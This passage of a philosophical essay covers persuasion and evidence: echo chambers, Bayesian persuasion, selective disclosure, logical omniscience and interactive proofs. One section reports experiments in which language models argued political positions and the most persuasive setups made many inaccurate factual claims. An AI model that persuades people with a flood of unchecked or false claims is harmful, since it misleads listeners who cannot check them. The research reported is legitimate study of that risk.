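Whole communities can depend on warnings of this kind. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes bubbles, whose members don't hear other voices, from echo chambers, whose members have been taught by their community to distrust those voices. Exposure to what they have missed can burst a bubble. It may make an echo chamber worse, because members expected outsiders to contradict them and may take the contradiction as a sign that their leaders were right.

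In Nguyen's toy example, a cult leader teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the cult and will make outsiders deny that the ghosts exist. When outsiders do deny it, Nguyen thinks this neutralises their testimony and also gives the followers some reason to trust the leader more. The second claim seems too generous to the followers. Outsiders would deny that the ghosts exist whether or not the ghosts were real, so the denial has about the same probability either way. Hearing it, even repeatedly, should not change how much the followers trust the leader.

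Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about child trafficking at a Washington pizza restaurant, is a real example. Edgar Welch, a member of an online forum that believed it, entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. According to Nguyen, the forum decided that he was a paid actor and took his report as further proof of the conspiracy. Its members would presumably have taken the discovery of captive children as proof too, and if so, they were reasoning like the courts that Spee described.

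Nguyen is mainly interested in a more sympathetic figure, a teenager whose parents and school have raised him inside an echo chamber. He was right to trust them as a child. He now seeks out new sources and carefully checks them against what he learned at home, but they fail the check. Nguyen holds that such a person may be blameless and that his community bears much of the responsibility.

The teenager may have made an error without being to blame for it. Nguyen points out that he would have judged the same evidence differently if he had met it in another order. But two strict conditionalizers who start with the same credences and learn the same things must end up agreeing, whatever the order. So if the teenager disagrees with a more fortunate twin who started with the same credences and learned the same things, at least one of them has departed from the rule. Perhaps the teenager remembers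 concluding that newspapers lie but has forgotten how little evidence he had for it. Few people could keep track of such things, and he was unlucky to need to.

Nguyen proposes a "social epistemic reboot" as the way out. The teenager would suspend all his beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and start again by tentatively trusting everyone's testimony equally. Unlike Descartes, he would not demand certainty or try to rely only on himself. Nguyen's example is Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father groomed him to lead the movement. Black left the movement and spent years rebuilding his view of the world.

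A member needs a reason to begin a reboot, but his beliefs seem to explain everything he meets. A reboot also goes beyond conditionalization, which never calls for setting evidence aside. Black's change began when Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student at his college, invited him to Shabbat dinners and was steadily kind to him. Someone who expects malice from outsiders may still be able to take in kindness as evidence, although he could also dismiss it as a trick.

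### Trapped priors

People may also distort evidence before they consider it, because what they perceive depends partly on what they expect. A man who is terrified of dogs may mistake a friendly dog's approach for an attack. If he then counts the attack as another reason to fear dogs, he is treating a product of his fear as evidence for it. A *trapped prior* is an expectation that survives contrary experience in this way and may even grow stronger.

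The woman thinks a year without a loss has probability 0.1 if the restaurant is going to close and 0.7 if it is not, so such a year should divide her odds on closure by 7. If she is so sure of failure that she misreads the profit as a loss, she multiplies her odds by 3 instead. Her arithmetic is correct for what she thinks she saw, but she has counted her expectation twice, once in her prior and once in her reading of the accounts.

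Someone who knows she would see a loss whatever a company's accounts contained should not change her beliefs when she sees one. Likewise, a man who is afraid of dogs should learn nothing from his impression of an attack if he would have had the same impression of any dog. He might stay as frightened as before without updating wrongly, but he would have no grounds for becoming more frightened, so his growing certainty is an error even if he cannot help it. A therapist who starts with photographs of dogs and later brings in a puppy is looking for experiences mild enough for him to perceive correctly.

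### Arguments one cannot refute

In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl defends a policy that looks deliberately closed-minded. He holds that people can sometimes know an argument is misleading even though they have spent time on it, find every step compelling and cannot locate a flaw. For example, nobody needs to find the mistake in a trick proof that 1 = 0 before rejecting it. Fantl extends the point to controversial questions in politics, religion and science.

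His case depends on how likely a misleading argument is to fool someone. Suppose a person gives a statistical argument a 0.05 chance of being sound. If she is an amateur, she would find it flawless with probability 0.9 if it were sound and 0.8 if it were not, so finding it flawless should raise her credence only to about 0.06. If she is a statistician who would be fooled by an unsound argument with probability 0.1, finding it flawless should raise her credence to about 0.32. The amateur's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that the argument is sound, so her ignorance protects what she already knows.

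Fantl goes further and argues that someone who knows an argument is misleading should usually not engage with it open-mindedly. He takes open-minded engagement to mean being willing to lose confidence if she can't find a flaw in the argument. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, even though listening often takes little effort, because the theorem assumes that she will respond as her present credences recommend. If she expects a clever speaker to talk her out of something she knows, she is in the position of Ulysses and may reasonably stay away.

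The weak point is that only people who know have this permission. Someone with a false belief may feel just as sure and dismiss the same arguments. She is unlucky if her belief had strong support, but if it never had much, she was already at fault, and dismissing the arguments keeps her from discovering her mistake. Fantl accepts that counterarguments sometimes destroy knowledge. He begins his book with a passage from Bertrand Russell, who granted that open-mindedness has limits in theory but thought it almost always wise to recommend in practice.

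Fantl also thinks that writers should present the opposing case fully, partly because this trains readers to judge the argument that follows. The adviser could likewise teach the woman to read a balance sheet before he argues from one. If she then found no flaw in his argument, she would have much less reason to dismiss it.

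## Selective presentation of acceptable inputs

When the woman with the savings worked out what the accounts would mean, she assumed that her adviser would show them to her regardless of what they contained. His promise does not require that, and lets him choose which of the things she would accept to show her. He may also have a preference about what she does. For example, if he fears that she will blame him for a loss, he would rather she kept her money. Economists have worked out how far such a sender can influence a recipient who makes no mistakes and knows the sender's preference.

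### The prosecutor's test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the best-known example. A judge cares only about reaching the correct verdict. Her credence that a defendant is guilty is 0.3, and she convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor shares her credence but wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, and he must by law report the full result.

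If the prosecutor orders no test, the judge acquits everyone. If he orders a perfect test, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He does best with a test that comes back positive for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 60 would then test positive, 30 of them guilty and 30 innocent.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
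| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the defendants who test positive are guilty, so a positive result raises the judge's credence in guilt to 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts, as the prosecutor wants. A negative result lowers her credence to 0, so she acquits. She therefore convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to win convictions.

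The prosecutor cannot raise the conviction rate above 60%. By conservation of expected evidence, her later credences must average 0.3, as they do here (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). She convicts only when her credence in guilt is at least 0.5, so if she convicted more than 60% of defendants, the average would be above 0.3. The prosecutor reaches the limit by raising her credence to exactly 0.5 for the defendants she convicts and lowering it to 0 for those she acquits.

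His method works because her verdict changes abruptly at 0.5. If she instead imposed a fine of 1,000 times her credence, the average fine would be 300 whatever test he chose, so he would gain nothing by choosing one test over another.

The judge gains nothing from the test either. If she acquits everyone, 70 of her 100 verdicts are correct. With the test, she correctly acquits 40 people and correctly convicts 30, so 70 verdicts are again correct. Good's theorem guarantees that she cannot expect free information to make her decisions worse, but the prosecutor's test does not make them better.

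The adviser could treat the woman in the same way. Her credence that the restaurant will close is 0.2, and she expects to gain by investing only if it is below 0.25. Suppose he orders a credit check that gives a warning for every restaurant that will close and for three-quarters of those that will survive. The probability of a warning is 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.8, and a warning raises her credence to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. She then no longer expects to gain by investing, so she may as well keep her money. He can therefore talk her out of investing 80% of the time, even though the restaurant would close only 20% of the time.

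Both senders must choose the test before they know its result, and report the result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic where law or custom enforces it. For example, the United States Supreme Court requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused. They also prove that a sender who has not made this commitment can never gain more than one who has, so a prosecutor who could hide results, or even lie, would still not persuade this judge to convict more than 60% of defendants.

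### Silence as bad news

Advisers often already know the facts and only have to decide which to mention. Suppose the woman's brother has a hygiene certificate with a grade from 1 to 10. She knows he has it and thinks every grade is equally likely. He can show it to her or hide it, but he cannot forge it.

He might plan to show her only a grade of 6 or above. If he showed her nothing, she would infer a grade between 1 and 5, or 3 on average, so he would do better to show her a 4 or a 5. But if he shows those as well, showing nothing would imply a grade between 1 and 3, so he should show her a 3. The same reasoning applies to a 2. In the end he has a reason to show her every grade except 1, so if she sees no certificate, she can infer that the grade is 1. Economists call this *unravelling*.

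Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published versions of the argument in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but may not misreport them. The salesman will never make a report that gives the buyer a lower opinion of the product than all the facts would, because he could present all the facts instead. The buyer's estimate of quality is therefore never lower than the full facts justify. But the buyer's estimates must average out to his original estimate, and so must the estimates that the full facts would justify. Since the two averages are equal and the buyer's estimate is never too low, it is never too high either, so the salesman conceals nothing relevant.

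A suspicious recipient can thus defend herself against an honest but selective sender without finding out anything for herself, provided she has time to take in whatever he shows her. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of the facts. If the brother has takings for twelve months and the woman can look at only three, he shows her the best three. She correctly assumes that none of the other nine was better than the worst of those three, but she learns less than she would from all twelve.

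### Silence with an innocent explanation

Unravelling also requires that the recipient be able to tell whether the sender is withholding anything. Milgrom's buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if the recipient cannot check this, and the sender might have no news, a sender with bad news can say nothing and pass for one who has no news.

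Suppose the woman thinks there is a 0.3 chance that her brother has last year's accounts. If he has them and they show no loss, he will produce them. If they show a loss, he will keep quiet. On her earlier figures, a loss has probability 0.42, and the probability that the accounts show a loss and the restaurant closes is 0.18. Her credence that it will close, given that he says nothing, is therefore

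(0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.18) / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.42) = 0.194 / 0.826

or about 0.23. She still invests, because this is below 0.25. If she had been certain that he had the accounts, his silence would have raised her credence to 0.43 and she would have kept her money.

She has made no mistake, and her credences still average 0.2 over everything that might have happened. But her brother has hidden a loss from her, and the filter could not prevent it because it restricts only what he sends, and he can send nothing. Silence also hurts honest people, since she would become slightly more suspicious of him even if he really had no accounts.

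Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, points out that the success of this strategy depends on how likely recipients think it is that the sender has news to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality tests are occasionally inconclusive. When a test shows that the product is poor, the seller says nothing, and buyers cannot tell whether the test was inconclusive. In such models, senders always withhold some information.

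### Choosing one's own evidence

A person might try the same thing on herself. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that people who want to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that this cannot work for someone who knows what she is doing and responds correctly to her evidence. He calls an inquiry biased towards an answer if the inquirer can expect it, on average, to increase the support for that answer.

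Salow compares the woman to a juror who has heard only the prosecution. The case sounds strong, but the juror knew that the prosecution would mention only incriminating facts, and these are no more incriminating than he expected. He should not yet think the defendant any more likely to be guilty. If the woman asks only her brother's friends about the restaurant, she should expect praise, so ordinary praise should hardly change her opinion of it and faint praise should lower it.

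A reasoner cannot guarantee support for a favoured conclusion by choosing when to stop collecting evidence. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and a gambler who wants to believe it favours heads tosses it until heads outnumber tails. This is bound to happen eventually. If it happens on the first toss, the result supports the biased coin by only 1.2 to 1. If it takes 99 tosses, with 50 heads and 49 tails, the result supports a fair coin by about 6 to 1. The gambler will often get weak evidence for what he wants to believe, but he risks getting stronger evidence against it.

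Stopping rules can still help someone who wants only to reach a particular level of confidence. As Salow acknowledges, a person who would be content with 0.9 can keep inquiring and stop once she reaches it. She is influencing her own confidence the way the prosecutor influences the judge's, and the same limit applies. If she starts at 0.45, she has at most an even chance of reaching 0.9.

Salow's conclusion depends on the claim that a reasoner's evidence always includes the facts about what her evidence is. He defends this claim with the example of a man who wants to believe that his colleagues like him. The man asks a friend who knows the truth to paint a white wall red if they do, and otherwise to shine a red light on it. Some philosophers think that seeing a red wall gives a person conclusive evidence that it is red, while seeing a white wall in red light gives him only evidence that it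 looks red. If so, the man might get proof that his colleagues like him without risking evidence that they don't. Salow finds this absurd and rejects the account of evidence that leads to it. He admits that his own view is radical and that some readers may prefer to accept that biased inquiry is possible.

Other philosophers think rational people can sometimes predict which way their opinions will move. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that this can happen when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the rational response to it is not obvious. In one of his examples, people have a few seconds to decide whether any word fits "P?A?ET". Those who think of "planet" know that one does, but those who think of nothing may be unsure whether there is no such word or they missed it. If Dorst is right, a sender could exploit this by choosing evidence that is easy to recognise when it favours his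 side and hard to interpret when it does not.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a LessWrong post, disputes that rational Bayesian updating can have this effect. Someone who knew her own success rate could avoid it. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a word exists, and that she would find it 0.6 of the time if it did. Failing to find one should lower her credence to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, but her expected credence after the search is still 0.5. Dorst's view is more plausible for someone who does not know how often she misses words, but such a person is less clearly an ideal reasoner.

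### Recipients with limited time

Salow assumes that the inquirer has already drawn every logical consequence of what she knows and never thinks of a new possibility. Bounded reasoners miss some consequences and sometimes think of new possibilities, so a sender has more ways to influence them.

Suppose the adviser gives the woman four documents. Two contain warnings, each of which triples her odds that the restaurant will close, and two contain good news, each of which divides those odds by three. If she reads all four, in any order, her credence ends at 0.2, where it began. But if she has time to read only the top two, her credence rises to 0.69 if they are the warnings and falls to 0.03 if they are the good news.

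She could ask herself why he put those two on top, as Milgrom's buyer would. But that also takes time, and she has to think of doing it. Salow cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for the finding that people generally give too little weight to how their evidence was selected. Kahneman calls this "what you see is all there is".

Internet searches involve a similar problem. Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* describes the philosopher's work on how the order and prominence of information might contribute to prejudice. A page of search results about an immigrant community might contain only true reports, but if the first few are about crime, a hurried reader may read only those.

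Questions can also influence a bounded reasoner. If the adviser asks who will cook when the head chef retires, the woman may spend the evening worrying about that and never ask how many customers will come from the new offices across the road. An ideal reasoner would already have considered both questions. The woman is like the reasoner with only two steps, which reached whichever conclusion the sender started it towards.

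### Conversations with language models

Experiments on persuasion give some idea how much one-sided information affects real people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. The researchers instructed each of 19 language models, including some of the most advanced available in May 2025, to argue for a chosen position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

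In the average condition, the conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position. Conversation was more persuasive than a written message. With OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a 200-word message moved people 6.9 points and a conversation moved them about 10.5. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

The researchers also randomly assigned the models different strategies. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Framing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to what the researchers knew about each person added only about 0.4 points, so choosing different arguments for different people made these models little more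 persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive. Across the strategies they compared, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested. They did not directly assign the number of claims, so other features of fact-heavy conversations may account for part of the association.

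Many of the claims were false. The researchers compared a sample of a language model's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers, then used the model to rate 466,769 claims. It rated 81% of them as accurate. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate.

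The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Perhaps a model that tries to produce many facts runs out of true ones. The filter might not stop the false claims, because it allows whatever the recipient would accept, and few people can check twenty claims in nine minutes.

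A participant who fully allowed for hearing only one side would change her mind only if the case was stronger or weaker than she expected. An average shift of more than nine points suggests that many people did not fully allow for this. But they may also have known little about the issues and been reasonably surprised by how much the model had to say. The experiments cannot easily separate these explanations, partly because a rating of agreement with a policy is not a degree of belief.

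### Whether selection adds anything new

Most of the senders described here provide new information, although the argument that nothing new can get through treats selective presentation as a substitute for it. The judge could not have worked out the test result, and the woman could not have worked out her brother's hygiene grade. The sender uses what was already there, such as the credence at which the judge convicts, to decide which new information to provide. He adds none only if he keeps to what the recipient already believes or could have derived, and he then depends entirely on her limits.

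A sender who sends only inputs that pass the filter can give a recipient real evidence and change her decision without making her more likely to be right. The judge, for example, learns something about every defendant but reaches exactly as many correct verdicts as she would by acquitting them all.

Every adviser has to select what to present, because nobody has time to hear everything he knows. If the woman's adviser has read forty documents and she has time for three, he could choose three that leave her with about the same credence as all forty would, or he could choose the three most alarming. Only the second choice looks like manipulation, but the filter cannot distinguish between the two choices because she would accept every document in either case.

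## New conclusions from old premises

The woman with the savings can reach a new conclusion without seeing a new document. When her adviser asks who will run the restaurant in its fourth year, she connects the five-year lease with her brother's plan to emigrate, and realises that two years' rent, or 96,000, will fall due after he has gone. She seems to have learned something that may change her mind, although she already knew both facts it depends on.

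### The scandal of deduction

In the 1950s Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed measuring the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out. On one version of their measure, a statement P with probability Pr(P) carries

INF(P) = −log₂ Pr(P)

bits. If someone rolls a fair die, "the number is even" has probability 1/2 and carries 1 bit, while "the number is four" has probability 1/6 and carries about 2.6 bits. Anyone told that the number is four can deduce that it is even, but the deduction adds no information, because "four" already rules out every odd number. The same is true of any valid argument. If the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, it cannot rule out anything that they leave open.

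The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction". *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) recounts that he imagined a clever freshman asking what use logic and mathematics would be if deduction gave people no new information. Michael Dummett thought that, if so, mathematics would be "merely a matter of getting things down on paper", an idea he called nonsense.

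Carl Hempel wrote in 1945 that Pythagoras's theorem asserts nothing "objectively or theoretically new" compared with the postulates of geometry, although it may be psychologically new to someone who had not noticed that they contained it. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that a suitable notation would let people see by inspection what follows from what. For arguments built from "and", "or", "not" and "if", a truth table makes this possible by listing every combination of true and false. But the table for an argument with 30 separate claims has more than a billion rows, and the table for one with 300 has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe.

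### Logical omniscience

In the usual models of knowledge, no theorem could be new to a reasoner, even psychologically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014) sets out two principles of these models. The first is that an agent who knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, also knows ψ. The second is that she knows every logical truth. An agent who satisfies both principles is *logically omniscient*, meaning she knows every logical consequence of what she knows.

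Probability theory has a similar requirement. Suppose the woman is certain of the monthly rent and the length of the lease but has not multiplied them to find that the total exceeds 200,000. If her credence that it does is 0.5, she has broken the laws of probability, which require a credence of 1. Conditionalization cannot describe what she gains by multiplying, because it starts from credences that already obey those laws.

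*The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* divides the problem into two questions: what else a person must know if she knows certain things, and how learning something changes her knowledge. An ideal reasoner knows everything in Cl(K), the set of logical consequences of what she knows, so hearing any of it doesn't change her knowledge. Both answers must be different in a theory of people who need proofs.

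### Hintikka's two kinds of information

Hintikka's solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. Deduction can increase *surface information*, the part that a reasoner can calculate by a mechanical procedure, but it never increases *depth information*, which is what Bar-Hillel and Carnap measured.

Hintikka had a strong reason for wanting a quantity that people can calculate. In first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" to the vocabulary of truth tables, no mechanical procedure can determine, for every argument, whether it is valid, so a reasoner has no general method for working out how much depth information she has. Hintikka thought such a measure was close to absurd, because one purpose of measuring information is to let people review what they know.

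On Hintikka's account, surface information grows when a step of the argument introduces a new individual. The diagonals that Socrates drew for the slave boy are a rough parallel, since they appear in neither the original square nor the question about it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many deductions still add no surface information, including every one that a truth table can check. Hintikka accepted this because a mechanical procedure exists for all of them. However, a truth table can have more rows than there are atoms in the universe, and then nobody can use it to check the deduction.

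### Suppositions

D'Agostino and Floridi try to explain how even these deductions can be informative. Suppose the woman knows that the landlord will either raise the rent or sell the building, that the restaurant will have to charge more if he raises the rent, and that it will also have to charge more if he sells. It follows that the restaurant will have to charge more, but she cannot reach that conclusion by combining only facts she has. She has to suppose that the landlord raises the rent and see what follows, then suppose that he does not, infer that he will sell, and see what follows from that.

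D'Agostino and Floridi call such a supposition *virtual information*, because the reasoner uses it temporarily even though her premises do not contain it. They count a deduction as uninformative only if it needs no virtual information. For example, someone who knows "P or Q" and "not P" can infer Q without supposing anything. They call this level of reasoning depth 0. At depth 1 a reasoner may make a supposition, at depth 2 she may make another inside it, and so on. Together, the finite depths cover every deduction that a truth table can check.

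For any fixed depth k, the number of steps a computer needs to decide whether a conclusion follows grows no faster than n to the power 2k + 2, where n is the length of the problem. If n is 1,000, that is on the order of a million steps at depth 0, a trillion at depth 1 and a billion billion at depth 2. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that a fast method for all depths at once would also give a fast method for a large family of other problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

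D'Agostino and Floridi report that Cut holds at each depth. Unlike the toy reasoner with two steps, the reasoner therefore gains no further conclusions at depth 1 from being told a claim she could already deduce at that depth. The closure premise can hold even for a limited reasoner if the limit is on how deeply she nests her suppositions, not on how long she can reason.

Real people have both limits. A chain of a thousand simple "if" statements stays at depth 0, so D'Agostino and Floridi count its conclusion as uninformative, but most people would lose their place long before the end. According to Panahy (2023), in *Semantic Information and the Complexity of Deduction*, Francesco Berto and Mark Jago's account fits this case better. On their view, a proof is informative if it rules out a logically impossible situation that a competent person could have taken seriously. Nobody can take seriously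 a situation in which the same sentence is both true and false. If a proof is short, accepting its premises while denying its conclusion is too close to such a contradiction for the proof to be informative. But people can learn something from a long proof even if every step is obvious. Panahy likes the idea but objects that Berto and Jago's definitions measure only the logical complexity of an argument, not the richness of its subject matter.

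### Checking and finding

The toy reasoner could benefit from a message without trusting its sender only if checking the message took fewer steps than deriving it. Arithmetic has a famous example. In 1644 Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1 among the prime numbers, which have no factors except 1 and themselves. In 1876 Édouard Lucas proved that it was not prime, but his method did not reveal its factors. At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in October 1903, Frank Nelson Cole presented them:

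2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

According to a well-known story, Cole worked out both sides on the blackboard without saying a word, and the audience applauded. He reportedly said later that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays".

Anyone who can multiply can check Cole's factorization of 2^67 − 1. Long multiplication of a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one takes 108 single-digit products and some addition. Finding the factors is much harder. Every factor of 2^67 − 1 is one more than a multiple of 134, which narrows the search, but the smaller of Cole's factors is the 1,445,580th such number above 1. Someone who tried one number a minute for eight hours a day would need more than eight years to reach it. Cole used faster methods, and a modern computer needs less than a second, but almost nobody in his audience could have found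 the factors unaided.

An audience member who did the multiplication did not have to take Cole's word for the result. Valaris holds in *Reasoning and Regress* that someone who knows a conclusion by reasoning must also know that it follows from the premises. By that standard, a listener who trusted Cole could know that the number was not prime, but only one who followed the multiplication knew it by reasoning.

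Many other problems are like this. A restaurant manager can quickly check whether a staff rota meets everyone's conditions, even if finding one that does would take her weeks. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly without being given a proof. Here "quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it.

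A sender cannot always supply a proof as short as Cole's. He can prove that a rota is possible by writing it down, but to prove that none is possible he may have to show that billions of rotas all fail. D'Agostino and Floridi cite another widely held conjecture, which implies that some logical truths, even in truth-table logic, have no proof short enough to be practical.

### Proof by conversation

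A conversation can sometimes replace a proof that would be too long to write down. In the 1980s computer scientists began to study *interactive proofs*, in which a *verifier* with limited computing power questions an untrusted *prover* who may have far more. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised one about graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if the points of one can be renamed so that its lines match those of the other exactly.

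The prover can convince the verifier that two graphs are isomorphic by showing her the matching names. He can also convince her that two graphs are not isomorphic without ruling out every possible matching, of which there are more than two billion billion for graphs with 20 points. To do this, they go through the following steps.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
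2. She renames its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover tells her which graph she started from.
4. She compares his answer with her coin.

Suppose one graph is a ring of six points and the other is two separate triangles. In both, every point has two lines. If the verifier scrambles the names and sends a graph in two pieces, the prover knows that she started from the triangles. With large graphs the difference may be very hard to find, but a prover with unlimited computing power can always find it if it exists. If the graphs are isomorphic, a scrambled copy of one looks the same as a scrambled copy of the other, so he can only guess, with a 1/2 chance of being right. His chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

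The verifier has to keep her coin flips secret, since a prover who saw them could pass every time. She also needs a prior. If her credence that the graphs differ starts at 0.001, 20 correct answers raise it to about 0.999, assuming the prover would always answer correctly if the graphs did differ.

Each correct answer names a graph that the verifier chose herself, so she already knew it. She learns that the prover could tell which graph she chose, and she could not have worked that out from the answer's content. A sender can thus convince her of something new even though she already believes every statement he makes. The closure theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns only the statements.

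In 1990 Adi Shamir proved how far this method extends. The class IP contains every yes-or-no question for which a quick verifier, who may toss coins, can be almost sure of reaching a correct "yes" with an honest prover and has only a small chance of accepting a false one from a dishonest prover. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Shamir's theorem is that the two classes are the same:

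IP = PSPACE

One question in PSPACE is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A full written strategy would need a reply to every sequence of moves the opponent might make. By Shamir's theorem, a prover can instead convince the verifier that a winning strategy exists through a conversation of manageable length.

Shamir's proof turns such questions into arithmetic, using a method that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had developed for checking enormous sums. An example shows how the method exposes a false claim. Let f(x, y) = x + 2xy, and suppose the prover claims that the values of f for the four combinations of x and y, each 0 or 1, add up to 5. The true total is 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4.

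The verifier asks for a formula that gives the total over y for any x. The true formula is 4x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, not the 5 the prover claimed, so he has to send a false one, such as 5x. She then picks a random number for x, say 7, which commits him to a total of 35 when the true total is 28. She asks for a formula for f(7, y). He needs one whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 35, so he sends 7 + 21y when the true formula is 7 + 14y. She picks 3 for y, and his formula gives 70. She works out f(7, 3) for herself, gets 49 and rejects his claim.

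The prover would have escaped detection only if the verifier had happened to pick a number at which the false formula agreed with the true one. Here the formulas agree only at 0, which the verifier is unlikely to pick if she chooses from a thousand numbers. With 30 variables instead of two, the full sum has more than a billion terms, but the verifier needs only 30 rounds.

A weak verifier who trusts only her own coin flips and calculations can therefore learn truths far beyond what computer scientists believe she could find alone, though nobody has proved that she couldn't quickly settle every question in PSPACE by herself. The theorem assumes a prover with far more computing power than any real adviser has. The verifier is well protected against false answers, but the prover may still choose which questions to answer.

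### Credences about unproved mathematics

Standard probability theory does not allow the verifier's credence of 0.999, because whether two given graphs are isomorphic is a mathematical fact, and an ideal reasoner would give the claim either 0 or 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) models a reasoner who can reasonably give it a credence between 0 and 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat credences as prices. A share in a claim pays 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and the reasoner's credence is the price at which it will buy or sell. Each day a separate process publishes more theorems, and the reasoner revises its prices. They call the reasoner a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

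Suppose a quick program can pick out a new claim every day, and all of these claims will eventually turn out to be theorems. If the reasoner kept assigning them probability 0.5, a trader could buy every one at that price and gain 0.5 each time, without end. A logical inductor must therefore learn to assign such claims probabilities close to 1, often long before anyone has proved them. But if no efficient strategy can do better than chance at predicting certain far-off digits of π, its credence that such a digit is 7 must approach 0.1.

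Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program could satisfy this condition. Over time, its credence approaches 1 in each theorem and 0 in each claim that the axioms refute. These guarantees hold only in the long run, so the program may be badly wrong at any given time, and it is far too slow to use. It is valuable as a model of how a reasoner can have good reason to change its credences when it learns a theorem. Every theorem that the separate process publishes already follows from the axioms, but it can still rightly change the program's credence in other claims that nobody has settled.

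### Choosing a conclusion

A reasoner can reasonably reach a conclusion that does not follow from her premises. Dietrich and Staras (2022), in *Reasoning in attitudes*, adapt an example from the philosopher John Broome. A traveller intends to visit Venice. She believes that she can get there only by boat or by train, and that the two are equally good. She can reason her way to an intention to take either one. Neither intention follows from what she started with, since she could just as reasonably have formed the other.

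Dietrich and Staras represent this with a rule that has a set of premises P and a set of permitted conclusions K. (Here K does not stand for her beliefs.) If the traveller has everything in P and nothing in K, she may add any one member of K. Once she intends to take the boat, the rule no longer applies, so she does not also form an intention to take the train. They consider several explanations of how she stops at one. Perhaps she remembers the intention she has already formed, or perhaps her reasoning depended on the belief that she had not yet chosen, which is now false.

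The traveller therefore has two possible end points where a deductive reasoner would have one. If a friend says "take the boat, then" and she agrees, he has led her to an end point she could have reached alone. But he has also settled a choice that her beliefs and intentions left open, and she can no longer reach the other end point by the same rules. The closure premise fails here in an unexpected direction, because accepting a conclusion she could already reach has narrowed the range of conclusions available to her.

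The woman with the savings may be in the same position if she wants to help her brother and thinks a loan would be as good as a share in the business. Her adviser could decide which one she chooses by drafting that agreement first, and she might not object.

Dietrich and Staras limit their claim about choice to intentions and other attitudes that are not meant to match the world. Beliefs are meant to match it, so a person who deduces a belief is not choosing between rival conclusions. Dietrich and Staras leave open whether people can ever form a belief because it would make them happy, which would give people some choice over their beliefs too.

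### New in practice or in principle

Someone who argues that a reasoner can learn nothing new from inputs it would already accept can grant nearly all of this and still repeat Hempel's reply that such conclusions are new in practice but not in principle. Cole's factors followed from the rules of arithmetic before he found them, and whether two graphs are isomorphic depends only on their points and lines.

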